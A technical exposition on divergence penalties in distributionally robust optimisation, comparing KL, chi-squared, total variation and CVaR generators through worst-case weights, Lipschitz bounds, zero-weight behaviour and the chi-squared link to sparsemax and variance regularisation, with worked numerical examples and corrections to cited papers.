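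**Loose bounds for KL.** The KL generator has modulus 1/n on [0, n], so λnκ is λ. With λ = 1, the general bound for the move from model A to model B is 4.05, which is useless because no two weight vectors are more than √2 apart. The actual change is 0.088. The range of the losses gives a much tighter bound. Model A's losses span 1.9 and model B's span less, so no ratio exceeds exp(1.9) ≈ 6.69. The modulus on [0, 6.69] is about 0.15, and the bound drops to 0.27.

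The constant for KL is twice as large as it needs to be, even without information about the losses. The KL weights are the softmax of the scaled losses (their exponentials divided by the sum). Nair (2025) proves in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* that the smallest Lipschitz constant of softmax is ½, although many papers assume 1. The weights therefore change by at most ‖ℓ − ℓ′‖/(2λ). The general proof uses the lowest KL curvature, which occurs at a ratio of n, when one example has all the weight. But moving weight involves at least two examples, and softmax is most sensitive when two examples each have nearly half the weight. Their ratios are then close to n/2, where the KL curvature is twice as large as at n.

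A different way of measuring distance removes n altogether. If the weights move in a direction v, the curvature of Σ qᵢ log qᵢ along it is Σ vᵢ²/qᵢ. Because the weights sum to one, Cauchy-Schwarz makes this at least (Σ |vᵢ|)². *Cautious Optimism* (2025), on learning algorithms for games, uses this calculation to show that the function has modulus 1 in the sum of absolute changes. Repeating the Lipschitz proof with this norm gives

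Σ |qᵢ − q′ᵢ| ≤ (largest |ℓᵢ − ℓ′ᵢ|) / λ.

For models A and B, adding 0.525 to every change in loss makes the changes +0.675 and −0.675 without affecting the weights. The bound is then 0.675, while the actual total change is 0.53. Lugosi and Neu use the same property of KL for general distributions, where the ratios have no upper limit and the generator has no positive modulus.

### A minimum price for moving weight

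The modulus also gives a lower bound on the divergence itself. Let

χ² = (1/n) Σ (rᵢ − 1)²

be the chi-squared divergence with generator (t − 1)². Melbourne's theorem states that, if φ has modulus κ on an interval containing all the ratios,

(1/n) Σ φ(rᵢ) ≥ (κ/2) χ².

The proof applies Jensen's inequality once. Because φ(t) − κt²/2 is convex and the ratios average to one, the average of φ(rᵢ) − κrᵢ²/2 is at least φ(1) − κ/2 = −κ/2. The average of φ(rᵢ) is therefore at least (κ/2) times the average of rᵢ² − 1, which equals (κ/2)χ². Melbourne instead compares the generators point by point. Once the slope of φ at 1 is zero, φ(t) is at least κ(t − 1)²/2 for every ratio t in the interval.

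The theorem limits how much weight any group can gain. By Cauchy-Schwarz, a group that makes up a fraction α of the data can gain at most √(α(1 − α)χ²) in total weight. In a divergence ball of radius ρ, χ² is at most 2ρ/κ, whatever the losses are. With κ = 1 and ρ = 0.05, a group that makes up 10% of the data can receive at most 19.5% of the weight.

With a penalty, the limit depends on the losses. Let σ be their standard deviation. Comparing the worst-case weights with equal weights in the inequality for J shows that the gain in weighted loss, less λ times the divergence, is at least λκχ²/2. Melbourne's theorem adds another λκχ²/2 for the divergence. The gain is thus at least λκχ², and by Cauchy-Schwarz it is at most σ√χ². Hence

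√χ² ≤ σ/(λκ).

Model A has σ = 0.57. With κ = λ = 1, its subgroup can gain at most 0.3 × 0.57 = 0.171 in weight, which would raise its share from 0.10 to 0.271. The chi-squared penalty gives it exactly this share.

Melbourne shows that the constant κ/2 is the best possible for a smooth generator with φ″(1) = κ. If the lowest curvature occurs far from 1, the bound can be very loose. Weights concentrated entirely on one of 100 examples have a KL divergence of log 100 ≈ 4.61, but the bound with κ = 1/100 is only 0.495.

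### How two papers state the assumption

Fidon and colleagues build the assumption into their definition of a phi-divergence. They require φ to be twice continuously differentiable and strongly convex on [0, n], with φ(z) ≥ φ(1) = 0 everywhere and φ′(1) = 0. They express strong convexity through tangents:

φ(z′) ≥ φ(z) + φ′(z)(z′ − z) + (ρ/2)(z′ − z)²,

where ρ is their symbol for the modulus. For a differentiable function this is equivalent to the definitions above. The condition φ′(1) = 0 only fixes the free linear term.

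Their main example, the KL generator z log z − z + 1, does not satisfy the definition as written, because its slope is minus infinity at zero and its second derivative is infinite there. The results on uniqueness, the gradient and the Lipschitz bound still hold for KL, because the proofs need only the chord inequality, not two derivatives at zero. With 1/β in place of λ, their penalty has modulus nρ/β and their Lipschitz constant is β/(nρ), which match the formulas above.

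Mehta and colleagues assume that the generator is αₙ-strongly convex on [0, n] and do not require it to be differentiable. The modulus αₙ may depend on the number of examples. For their convergence analysis, they also assume that each example's loss is convex, Lipschitz and smooth in the parameters.

The paper quotes two different sets of values for this modulus:

| Divergence and generator | Value in the main text | Value in the appendix | Modulus of the penalty when λ = 1 |
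|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared, x² − 1 | 2n | 2 | 2n |
| KL, x log x | 1 | 1/n | 1 |

The appendix values are the moduli of the generators. The main text also describes its values as generator moduli, but they are the moduli of the penalties, which are n times larger. The paper's Lipschitz constant, 1/(αₙnλ) in the present notation, already includes the factor n, so the appendix values are the correct ones to use for αₙ. Using 2n for chi-squared would count n twice.

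The sentence after that lemma contains another slip, giving the Lipschitz constants as 2nλ for chi-squared and λ for KL. The lemma implies their reciprocals, 1/(2nλ) and 1/λ. With the printed values, a stronger penalty would make the weights more sensitive to the losses, but it makes them less sensitive.

### Sufficient or necessary?

The earlier pair of examples, with losses θ and −θ, is enough to show how the kinds of convexity differ in their consequences. For λ = 1 and θ > 0, the table gives the worst-case ratio of the example with loss θ for the three generators used earlier to distinguish those kinds.

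| Generator | Kind of convexity | Ratio of the worse example | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| \|t − 1\| | Convex only | 1 if θ < 1, 2 if θ > 1, anything between if θ = 1 | The larger of 0 and θ − 1 |
| (t − 1)⁴ | Strictly convex | 1 + (θ/4)^(1/3), for θ up to 4 | 3(θ/4)^(4/3), for θ up to 4 |
| ½(t − 1)² | Strongly convex | 1 + θ, for θ up to 1 | θ²/2, for θ up to 1 |

**Uniqueness** needs only strict convexity, as the second row illustrates, and strict convexity is close to necessary. Suppose φ is a straight line on an interval of ratios below n/2, with n at least 3. Then we can choose losses so that two examples have the same loss and both their ratios lie inside the interval. Moving a little weight from one example to the other changes neither the weighted loss nor the penalty, so the worst case is not unique.

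Several papers assume less than strong convexity. *Empirical Risk Minimization with f-Divergence Regularization* (2026), which penalises a probability distribution over models, assumes a strictly convex and twice differentiable generator. *Unbiased Gradient Estimation for Distributionally Robust Learning* (2020) defines its divergences using a non-negative convex φ that is zero only at 1. The generator |t − 1| meets that definition, but its worst-case weights can be tied.

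The robust loss is **differentiable** as a function of the losses exactly when the worst-case weights are unique, because every set of worst-case weights is a subgradient. Strict convexity of the penalty guarantees unique weights, so it also guarantees differentiability. More generally, by a theorem in Rockafellar's *Convex Analysis*, a closed convex function is essentially strictly convex exactly when its conjugate is essentially smooth. "Essentially" covers behaviour at the boundary, and "smooth" here means differentiable, with no Lipschitz condition on the gradient. *Regularized Large Neighborhood Search* (2026) uses this theorem to deduce the strict convexity of a penalty on the simplex from the differentiability of its conjugate.

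**The Lipschitz bound** needs more than strict convexity. With the generator (t − 1)⁴, a loss of θ = 0.004 moves the ratio by 0.1, which is 25 times the loss, and a loss of θ = 0.000004 moves it by 0.01, which is 2,500 times the loss. The weights are unique and continuous, but no finite Lipschitz constant holds near θ = 0. Lugosi and Neu describe the general pattern for the powers |t − 1|ᵖ with p > 2. These divergences satisfy uniform convexity, a weaker condition than strong convexity, in which the margin grows like the p-th power of the distance. The conjugate is then smooth only to the power p/(p − 1), which for p = 4 is the 4/3 in the table.

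The worst-case weights satisfy a Lipschitz bound for all possible losses if and only if the penalty is strongly convex on the simplex. A strongly convex generator is sufficient for this but not necessary. On an unbounded population, the KL generator has no positive modulus of strong convexity, yet the KL penalty is strongly convex when changes in the weights are measured by the sum of their absolute values.

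Melbourne's bound needs only a generator that lies above a parabola touching it at 1, so the generator need not be strongly or even strictly convex. For example, replacing the part of (t − 1)² between t = 2 and t = 3 with a straight line gives a convex function that never falls below (t − 1)², so its divergence is at least χ². Comparing the generator directly with a parabola can also improve the constant. For KL with 100 examples, the constant rises from κ/2 = 0.005 to about 0.037.

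Some results depend on the curvature of φ at a single point. *Statistical Limit Theorems in Distributionally Robust Optimization* assumes only that φ is twice continuously differentiable near 1 with φ″(1) > 0. This is enough because the divergence ball shrinks as the sample grows, so the behaviour of φ far from 1 does not affect the limit.

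## Continuous differentiability and behaviour at zero weight

Strong convexity stops the weights from jumping when a loss changes slightly, and continuous differentiability stops them from staying the same when a loss changes. Neither condition implies the other. The generator (t − 1)⁴ has a continuous derivative everywhere but is not strongly convex near 1, while a strongly convex generator can have a kink.

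A convex function that is differentiable on an open interval is also continuously differentiable there, because its derivative never decreases and a derivative cannot skip intermediate values. Continuity needs a separate check only at the ends of the interval, and for a generator the most important end is zero.

### A kink in a strongly convex generator

Take the chi-squared generator and add a kink of size c > 0:

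φ(t) = ½(t − 1)² + c|t − 1|.

The modulus is still 1, but the slope now jumps from −c to c at t = 1, so moving a ratio away from 1 costs c per unit from the very start, in either direction. An example whose loss is close to the threshold η has too little to gain to cover that cost. With s = (ℓᵢ − η)/λ for the scaled loss, the ratios are:

| Scaled loss s | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Below −1 − c | 0 |
| From −1 − c to −c | 1 + s + c |
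| From −c to c | 1 |
| Above c | 1 + s − c |

No segment is steeper than 1, so the weights satisfy the same Lipschitz bound as without the kink. The kink adds a flat segment in the middle, where every example whose scaled loss lies within c of the threshold has a ratio of exactly 1.

This can change which model robust training selects. With λ = 1 and no kink, model A's subgroup receives 27.1% of the weight. With c = 0.5, the threshold is 0.69, the ratios are 1.81 and 0.91, and the subgroup's share falls to 18.1%. Model B's losses span 0.55, less than the flat segment's width of 1, so its weights stay equal and its robust loss is its plain average, 0.305. Model A's robust loss is 0.326, so robust training still selects model B. Above c ≈ 0.66 it selects model A. From c = 0.95 model A's weights are equal too, so robust training compares these two models by their average losses, as ordinary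 training does.

In general, the weights stay equal and the robust loss equals the average loss whenever the losses span no more than 2λc. With a smooth generator and a large λ, the robust loss exceeds the average loss by about the variance divided by 2λφ″(1), which is half the rise in the weighted loss. That approximation does not apply here because φ″(1) does not exist.

The threshold also stops being unique. For model B with c = 0.5, any η from 0.30 to 0.75 gives every example a ratio of 1. All of these thresholds minimise the dual and give the same gradient in the model's parameters. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) make this point in *Non-convex Distributionally Robust Optimization*, where they assume that the conjugate φ∗ is smooth, which amounts to strong convexity of the generator and allows kinks.

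If φ is differentiable, each positive ratio r corresponds to exactly one scaled loss, φ′(r). Two examples with different losses can then have the same weight only if that weight is zero. A modeller who wants every difference in loss to affect the weights therefore needs φ to be differentiable at positive ratios, though one who regards small differences as noise might prefer a φ with a kink.

### Total variation and CVaR

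The variation generator |t − 1| has the kink but not the quadratic term, so it fails both conditions. Moving a unit of weight from example i to the worst example raises the weighted loss by ℓmax − ℓᵢ and the penalty by 2λ, with λ for the decrease and λ for the increase. An example whose loss is more than 2λ below the largest therefore gets zero weight, and one whose loss is less than 2λ below keeps its original weight, unless it is itself a worst example. All the freed weight goes to the example or examples with the largest loss.

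The dual gives the same rule. The conjugate, as Love and Bayraksan list it, is −1 for s below −1 and s for s between −1 and 1, and it is infinite above 1. The threshold therefore cannot be lower than ℓmax − λ. Raising it from there never lowers the dual expression, so η = ℓmax − λ is a minimiser, and substituting it gives

robust loss = (1/n) Σ max(ℓᵢ, ℓmax − 2λ).

This is the plain average of the losses after every loss below the cut-off has been raised to it. The worst example has s = 1, where the conjugate's graph ends. That example's ratio comes from the requirement that the weights sum to one, rather than from the derivative of the conjugate.

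Model A's losses differ by 1.90. With λ = 0.96, the cut-off lies below the majority's losses, so all weights stay equal and the subgroup has 10% of the weight. With λ = 0.94, the majority falls below the cut-off and the subgroup has 100%. The robust loss rises only from 0.290 to 0.308, but the gradient switches from an equal average over all 100 examples to an average over the ten in the subgroup. The rule is also sensitive to errors, because the largest loss alone sets the cut-off. With λ = 1, a single mislabelled example with a loss of 10 would take all the weight from either model's other examples.

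CVaR fails differently, because its ratios jump from 0 to the cap 1/α at the threshold, and an example exactly at the threshold can have any ratio in between. The penalty strength λ has no effect, since the generator takes only the values zero and infinity and multiplying it by λ leaves it unchanged. With α = 0.1 and 100 examples with distinct losses, the ten examples with the highest losses have a weight of 0.1 each. If the tenth and eleventh highest losses differ by 0.001 and those two examples then swap places, a tenth of the total weight moves from one to the other.

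*Distributionally Robust Rational Inattention* (Melo, 2026) uses the same generator in an economic model of a person who pays for information and distrusts their own prior beliefs. Its duality theorem does not require a differentiable generator, so it covers CVaR. The results that express the worst-case distribution through a derivative of φ∗ do not apply directly to CVaR, because that derivative is undefined at the threshold, where tied states lie. Melo uses subgradients there and treats the resulting ties as economically interesting.

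### Two ways to smooth CVaR

One repair adds the KL generator below the cap:

φ(t) = t log t − t + 1 for t up to 1/α, and infinity beyond.

The curvature is 1/t, which is at least α on this interval, so the generator is strongly convex with modulus α. The ratio is eˢ until it reaches 1/α, then stays at 1/α. The jump at the threshold is gone, but the curve is still flat at the cap because the generator is not differentiable there.

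The conjugate is eˢ − 1 for s up to log(1/α), and the straight line (1 + s + log α)/α − 1 for larger s. Jin and colleagues' table mistakenly gives it as the minimum of the two expressions for every s. The line is tangent to the exponential curve and never rises above it, so the minimum is always the line, whose slope would give every example the maximum ratio 1/α. The same table also lists ½(t − 1)² with the conjugate of (t − 1)².

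Their own proposal, which they call smoothed CVaR, replaces the generator with

φ(t) = t log t + ((1 − αt)/α) log((1 − αt)/(1 − α)) for t below 1/α.

The formula equals 1/α times the KL divergence of a Bernoulli distribution with mean αt from one with mean α. Under CVaR, an example is either in the worst fraction or out of it, but here αt acts as a degree of membership that starts at α for every example and can move towards 0 or 1.

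The conjugate is (1/α) log(1 − α + αeˢ), and its derivative gives the ratio

r = eˢ/(1 − α + αeˢ).

This is a logistic curve that rises from 0 towards the cap without reaching either, and passes through 1 at the threshold. The generator's curvature, 1/(t(1 − αt)), is lowest halfway to the cap, where it equals 4α. The modulus of strong convexity is therefore 4α, and the slope of the logistic curve never exceeds 1/(4α), the constant that Jin and colleagues prove.

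For model A with α = 0.3 and λ = 1, the three versions compare as follows:

| Generator | Subgroup ratio | Majority ratio | Rise in one subgroup ratio if its loss rises by 0.01, with η fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 3.33 | Anything from 0 to 3.33, averaging 0.741 | 0 |
| KL-regularised CVaR | 3.33 | 0.741 | 0 |
| Smoothed CVaR | 2.32 | 0.853 | 0.007 |

Smoothed CVaR approaches ordinary CVaR as λ falls to zero. At λ = 0.1, its ratios for model A are already 3.333 and 0.741 to three decimal places. The limit splits the remaining weight evenly among the tied majority examples, whereas ordinary CVaR does not specify how to split it.

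Jin and colleagues tested smoothed CVaR on ResNet-18, a standard image network, with α = 0.02 and λ = 0.1. One task was to predict people's ages from more than 160,000 photographs of faces, and the other was to classify images from an unbalanced version of CIFAR-10. They trained one model on CVaR and another on smoothed CVaR, and evaluated both by ordinary CVaR, which if anything favours direct training. Direct training on CVaR produced many spikes in the training curve, while the smoothed version trained more steadily and finished with a significantly lower CVaR. Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to CVaR's lack of smoothness. The batch size probably contributed too, because in a batch of 128 examples with α = 0.02, only two or three typically lie above the threshold and receive any weight from CVaR.

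### When an example can lose all its weight

Under a penalty, an example has zero weight if its scaled loss is φ′(0) or lower. This cannot happen if φ′(0) is minus infinity, because adding a little weight to an example at zero would then reduce its share of the penalty at an unlimited rate per unit of weight, which more than offsets any finite difference in loss. If φ′(0) is finite, that rate is limited, and an example with a sufficiently low loss stays at zero.

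A divergence ball can contain weights equal to zero only if φ(0) is finite, whatever the slope of φ at zero. Love and Bayraksan use φ(0) to classify divergences. In their terms, a divergence can "suppress" a scenario (a possible outcome) if it allows a positive reference probability to fall to zero. It can "pop" a scenario if it allows a zero reference probability to become positive, which requires φ(t)/t to have a finite limit as t grows.

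Applied to the generators tabulated earlier and to CVaR, these limits give:

| Generator | φ(0) | φ′(0) | Limit of φ(t)/t | Zero weight under a penalty | Zero weight in a ball | Can pop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 1 | −∞ | ∞ | Never | Possible | No |
| Reversed KL | ∞ | −∞ | 1 | Never | Never | Yes |
| Chi-squared | ½ | −1 | ∞ | Possible | Possible | No |
| Reversed chi-squared | ∞ | −∞ | ½ | Never | Never | Yes |
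| Squared Hellinger | 2 | −∞ | 2 | Never | Possible | Yes |
| J-divergence | ∞ | −∞ | ∞ | Never | Never | No |
| Variation | 1 | −1 | 1 | Possible | Possible | Yes |
| CVaR | 0 | 0 | ∞ | Possible | Possible | No |

Swapping the arguments of a divergence exchanges its ability to suppress with its ability to pop. The adjoint φ̃(t) = tφ(1/t) satisfies φ̃(t)/t = φ(1/t), which tends to φ(0) as t grows. A symmetric divergence therefore has both abilities or neither.

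Popping does not arise when the reference is uniform over the training examples, because none of them has zero weight. It matters if the modeller adds hypothetical cases, though even then only a case with the largest loss overall can pop. When the scenarios mix observations with expert opinion, Love and Bayraksan recommend divergences that allow popping. They advise against suppression when the scenarios are high-quality observations, but suggest it may help when the data are poorly sampled. They do not test this advice by comparing decisions on new data.

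**Why a KL ball can suppress.** In the table, KL never gives zero weights as a penalty but can do so as a ball, because the ball's constraint can stop binding. While the constraint binds, its multiplier λ is positive and the worst-case weights solve the penalised problem with that λ, so they are all positive. But KL divergence from uniform is bounded on a finite set of examples. If k of the n examples share the largest loss, spreading all the weight evenly over them gives a divergence of log(n/k). Once the radius reaches this value, the ball contains those weights and a larger ball cannot raise the weighted loss further. The multiplier is then zero, and all the other examples lose their weight at the same radius.

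For model A this happens at a radius of log 10 ≈ 2.30. It never happens with a penalty, which corresponds to a fixed positive λ. At λ = 0.1, each majority example still has a ratio of about 0.00000006. A computer can nevertheless round a tiny positive weight to zero. Love and Bayraksan note that e⁻⁸⁰⁰ is zero to machine precision, so an example whose loss is 800λ below the largest has a stored weight of zero.

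Their numerical example is a small electricity-planning problem with six equally likely scenarios. At the radius for an approximate 95% confidence region, the chi-squared ball already gives zero weight to three scenarios. The KL ball, with a radius of 0.9225, gives 72% of the weight to the most expensive scenario and at least 0.5% to each of the others. As the radius grows, chi-squared removes scenarios one at a time, starting with the cheapest, whereas KL removes all but the most expensive at once. For six scenarios with a single worst one, the formula gives log 6 ≈ 1.79 as the radius at which KL does this.

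Melo writes that a worst-case distribution with zeros is unattainable under KL ambiguity, and that the multiplier is positive for every positive radius. Both statements hold for a KL penalty and for small enough balls, but with a uniform reference and one worst state they fail once the radius reaches log n. Love and Bayraksan's account is therefore correct for large balls.

### Differentiability at zero itself

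The endpoint also affects how the differentiability condition should be stated. Fidon and colleagues require two continuous derivatives on the closed interval [0, n], but KL, their main example, lacks them at zero, though only there.

The thesis *Trustworthy Deep Learning for Medical Image Segmentation* (2023) gives a later version of their argument, whose proof uses little of the requirement. The proof derives the worst-case weights from the identity (φ′)⁻¹ = (φ∗)′, which it justifies by strong convexity and one continuous derivative. This step does not use a second derivative. For KL, the slope log t takes every real value exactly once for positive t, and its inverse is eˢ, so the identity holds without any derivative at zero.

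Melo's version of the condition fits KL better because it requires φ to be twice continuously differentiable only for t > 0, with φ(1) = φ′(1) = 0 and φ″(1) > 0. Differentiability for t > 0 and strong convexity on [0, n] are enough for the results on worst-case weights.

Read literally, the closed interval also has an awkward consequence. Any generator that satisfies it has a finite slope at zero, and a finite slope is exactly what allows zero weights. Suppose one example has a lower loss than the other n − 1, which are all equal. It loses its whole weight when the gap reaches

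λ(φ′(n/(n − 1)) − φ′(0)),

which is finite for every such generator. The definition as written thus admits only generators that can discard examples, and excludes KL, which cannot.

This affects the claim by Fidon and colleagues that their method is a principled form of hard example mining, the practice of concentrating training on examples that a model handles badly. The claim rests on a weight that increases with the loss. Suppose only ℓᵢ changes, to ℓᵢ′. The inequality behind the Lipschitz bound becomes

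(qᵢ − qᵢ′)(ℓᵢ − ℓᵢ′) ≥ λnκ‖q − q′‖²,

so qᵢ can never fall when ℓᵢ rises. If qᵢ stayed the same, the left side would be zero and no other weight could change either. Any other example j with positive weight satisfies ℓⱼ − η = λφ′(rⱼ), so the threshold would also be unchanged. But then ℓᵢ − η = λφ′(rᵢ) could not hold both before and after the change if qᵢ is positive. The weight must therefore rise strictly, as long as example i and at least one other example have positive weight.

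Both provisos are needed because a weight can stay constant as its loss rises. With the chi-squared generator, λ = 1 and 99 examples at a loss of 2, the remaining example has zero weight at a loss of 0 and at 0.98, and gains weight only above 0.99. In the thesis proof, a multiplier μᵢ for the constraint that weights are non-negative offsets the change in loss while the weight is zero. Similarly, an example that already has all the weight cannot gain more. "Increases with the loss" is therefore correct for KL when there are at least two examples, but for a generator with a finite slope at zero it must mean "never decreases".

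The flat stretch causes a practical problem for the sampling method of Fidon and colleagues, which draws examples with probabilities equal to these weights and stores the loss from each example's last use. The method never draws an example with zero weight, so that example's stored loss goes out of date. Even if its true loss has become large, the method can draw it again only if the threshold falls far enough to give the old loss a positive weight. With KL, every example keeps some chance of being drawn, though it may be very small.

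## The chi-squared penalty: weights linear in the loss, with a cut-off

Of the generators tabulated earlier, only the chi-squared generator φ(t) = ½(t − 1)² is both strongly convex and continuously differentiable at every ratio t ≥ 0. Its second derivative is 1 everywhere, so its modulus κ = 1 does not depend on the number of examples. Its slope, t − 1, is finite at zero.

### The weights

Because φ′(t) = t − 1, the stationarity condition ℓᵢ − η = λφ′(rᵢ) is linear in the ratio. Replacing any negative solution with zero gives

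rᵢ = max(0, 1 + (ℓᵢ − η)/λ).

Let τ = η − λ be the cut-off, the loss at which the ratio reaches zero. The formula becomes

rᵢ = max(0, ℓᵢ − τ)/λ,

so an example's ratio is the excess of its loss over the cut-off, measured in units of λ. The ratios average to one, which means that the total excess Σ max(0, ℓᵢ − τ) must equal nλ. One can picture τ starting at the largest loss and moving down until the total excess reaches nλ. Above the cut-off, equal differences in loss always produce equal differences in weight.

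### Projection onto the simplex

In terms of the weights, the chi-squared penalty is (λn/2) Σ (qᵢ − 1/n)². Let ℓ̄ be the average loss and V the variance of the losses, and define a point z with coordinates

zᵢ = 1/n + (ℓᵢ − ℓ̄)/(λn).

Completing the square turns the objective, for any weights that sum to one, into

ℓ̄ + V/(2λ) − (λn/2) Σ (qᵢ − zᵢ)².

Only the last term depends on q, so the worst-case weights are the Euclidean projection of z onto the simplex, the point of the simplex closest to z.

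With three examples, the simplex is a triangle and z lies in its plane. For very large λ, z is close to the centre, where all weights are equal. As λ falls, z moves away in a straight line. While z is inside the triangle, its coordinates are the worst-case weights. Once z leaves the triangle, the example with the smallest loss has zero weight, and the projection moves along an edge towards the corner for the largest loss. If k of n examples tie for the largest loss and the next loss is lower by a gap g, those k examples share all the weight once λ ≤ gk/n. For model A this happens at λ = 1.9 × 10/100 = 0.19.

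Projection onto a convex set never increases the distance between two points. This gives a second proof of the earlier Lipschitz bound, since changing the losses from ℓ to ℓ′ moves z by at most ‖ℓ − ℓ′‖/(λn).

Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, use the same projection, which they call sparsemax, to turn a classifier's scores into class probabilities, because they wanted an alternative to softmax that could give some classes a probability of exactly zero. Adding a constant to every coordinate does not change the projection, so the chi-squared weights are sparsemax applied to the losses divided by λn. Blondel, Martins and Niculae (2019), in *Learning Classifiers with Fenchel-Young Losses*, derive softmax and sparsemax from the same maximisation problem, with negative entropy as the penalty for softmax and half the squared norm for sparsemax.

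Martins and Astudillo also differentiate the projection. Suppose k examples have positive weight and the loss of one of them rises by a small ε. That example's weight rises by (1 − 1/k)ε/(λn), and each of the other k − 1 positive weights falls by ε/(kλn), regardless of its size. These rates change abruptly when a weight reaches zero or becomes positive. The robust loss therefore has a continuous gradient with respect to the losses, but its second derivative jumps at those points.

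### Finding the cut-off by sorting

The cut-off is easy to compute once we know how many examples lie above it. If these are the k largest losses, with sum Sₖ, then Sₖ − kτ = nλ and

τ = (Sₖ − nλ)/k.

When the losses are sorted from largest to smallest, k is the largest index j for which the first j losses exceed the j-th by a total of less than nλ.

The test works because the total never falls as k grows. Moving from k to k + 1 adds k times the gap between the k-th loss and the next one. The test therefore passes up to some k and fails for every larger k. At the last k that passes, the k-th loss lies above τ and the next loss does not.

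Take five examples with losses 4, 2, 1, 0.6 and 0, and let λ = 1, so that nλ = 5.

| k | k-th largest loss | Total excess of the k largest losses over it | Less than 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.6 | 5.2 | No |
| 5 | 0 | 7.6 | No |

Three examples keep positive weight. The cut-off is (7 − 5)/3 = 0.667, and the ratios are 3.333, 1.333, 0.333, 0 and 0.

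Computing the ratios without the floor at zero, then replacing negative ones with zero and rescaling the rest, can give the wrong weights. Without the floor, the ratios here are 3.48, 1.48, 0.48, 0.08 and −0.52. Rescaling would leave the fourth example with some weight, but its correct weight is zero. Raising the last ratio to zero adds 0.52 to the sum, and the projection offsets this by subtracting equally from the remaining ratios. Subtracting 0.13 from each of the four would make the fourth negative, so it is also set to zero, and the first three are reduced slightly more to make up the difference.

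*Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (2019) credits the threshold form of the projection to a 1974 paper by Held and colleagues. Carreira-Perpiñán and Wang give a short proof of the sorting algorithm from the optimality conditions in *Projection onto the probability simplex* (2013). They also note that Brucker solved a more general problem in 1984.

*The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) describes a faster alternative to sorting that resembles the search for a median and takes on the order of n operations on average. The method picks one loss at random as a trial cut-off. If the total excess above it is less than nλ, the true cut-off is lower, and every example at or above the trial value has positive weight. Otherwise, every example at or below it has zero weight. The search then continues on the undecided examples only.

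### Mean plus variance

The completed square also gives the value of the robust loss:

robust loss = ℓ̄ + V/(2λ) − (λn/2) × (squared distance from z to the simplex).

The coordinates of z always sum to one, so z lies in the simplex exactly when none of them is negative. This requires ℓ̄ − ℓmin ≤ λ, where ℓmin is the smallest loss. The distance is then zero, and

**robust loss = ℓ̄ + V/(2λ).**

This formula is exact, whereas for other generators a similar one is only an approximation for large λ. It can be checked directly from the ratios 1 + (ℓᵢ − ℓ̄)/λ, which give a weighted loss of ℓ̄ + V/λ and a divergence of V/(2λ²). The penalty is λ times the divergence, so it subtracts half of the gain V/λ.

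The identity explains why robust training in the first example preferred model B for any λ below about 9.9. Model A's mean is 0.015 lower than model B's, and its variance is 0.298 higher. The two robust losses are therefore equal when 0.015 = 0.298/(2λ), which gives λ ≈ 9.9.

Levy and colleagues state the identity for λ ≥ B, where B bounds the range of the losses. This condition is sufficient but can be much stronger than necessary, because the identity requires only that λ be at least the mean loss minus the smallest loss. If 99 examples have a loss of 0 and one has a loss of 10, the range is 10, but the identity holds for every λ ≥ 0.1.

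### Once the cut-off binds

If λ < ℓ̄ − ℓmin, the point z lies outside the simplex and the robust loss is strictly less than ℓ̄ + V/(2λ). Let π be the fraction of examples with positive weight, and let m and v be the mean and variance of their losses. Their ratios must average 1/π, so each is 1/π + (ℓᵢ − m)/λ. Substituting these ratios into the objective gives

robust loss = m + πv/(2λ) − (λ/2)(1/π − 1).

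The first term is the average of the worst fraction π of the losses, which is CVaR at level π. The second penalises variance within that fraction only. The third subtracts the penalty for giving zero weight to the other examples. For the five losses above, π = 0.6, m = 2.333 and v = 1.556, so the robust loss is 2.467. Using the mean and variance of all five losses gives 2.501.

Levy and colleagues give a different expression at this step, with v/(2λ) as the second term and +(λ/2)(1/π − 1)² as the third. For the five losses it gives 3.33, which is impossible because the weighted loss is 3.27 before the penalty is subtracted. Both expressions reduce to ℓ̄ + V/(2λ) when π = 1, so the error does not affect Levy and colleagues' identity.

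The cut-off also ensures that the robust loss never falls when the loss on an example rises. The derivative of the robust loss with respect to ℓᵢ is the weight qᵢ, which is never negative. The derivative of the mean plus a variance penalty, ℓ̄ + V/(2λ), is (1/n)(1 + (ℓᵢ − ℓ̄)/λ), which is negative for any loss more than λ below the mean, so making the model worse on its easiest examples could improve that objective.

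Even with λ fixed, the objective can change form during training. As a model's losses become more even, the cut-off stops binding, and robust training shifts from concentrating on the worst examples to penalising the variance of the losses. At λ = 0.1, the cut-off binds for model A, whose smallest loss is 0.19 below its mean loss, but not for model B, whose smallest loss is 0.055 below its mean.

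### Why the robust problem stays convex

The robust loss is convex in the model's parameters when each example's loss is, as the dual showed. This also follows from its definition as a maximum of convex functions, one for each set of non-negative weights. By the completed square, ℓ̄ + V/(2λ) is the same maximum taken over all weights that sum to one, including negative ones. A negative weight turns a convex loss into a concave term, so this argument does not show that ℓ̄ + V/(2λ) is convex.

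Suppose there are two examples, one with a constant loss of 4 and the other with loss θ², and let λ = 1. The variance-penalised objective is

θ⁴/8 − θ²/2 + 4.

It has a local maximum at θ = 0, where the second example has zero loss, and its minima are at θ = ±√2. Direct minimisation would therefore raise the second loss from 0 to 2, making the losses more equal without reducing the first. The robust loss is convex. It equals 3.5 for every θ between −√2 and √2 and rises outside that interval. But the second example has zero weight throughout the interval, so minimising the robust loss does not favour θ = 0 over θ = 1.

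Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, plot another case, in which the loss is |θ − X| and X is equally likely to be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. The standard deviation of this loss has several local minima. Ghosh, Squillante and Wollega (2018), in *Efficient Stochastic Gradient Descent for Distributionally Robust Learning*, note that a direct penalty of this type can be non-convex even if every loss is strongly convex.

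### Variance regularisation and its relatives

Duchi and Namkoong were looking for a better way to control a model's expected loss on new data. Standard bounds limit this expected loss, with high probability, to the training average plus a multiple of √(V/n) and a smaller term of order 1/n. Maurer and Pontil had proposed minimising the training average plus such a standard-deviation term directly, but the problem is generally non-convex. Duchi and Namkoong replaced it with a chi-squared ball of radius ρ/n, for which the worst weighted loss is

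ℓ̄ + √(2ρV/n)

when no weight reaches zero. The formula follows from the ratios above. Their divergence is V/(2λ²), which equals ρ/n when λ = √(nV/(2ρ)), and the weighted loss ℓ̄ + V/λ then takes the stated value. The condition for equality is again ℓ̄ − ℓmin ≤ λ, with this value of λ. When it fails, the worst weighted loss falls short of the formula by at most 2Mρ/n, where M is the range of the losses.

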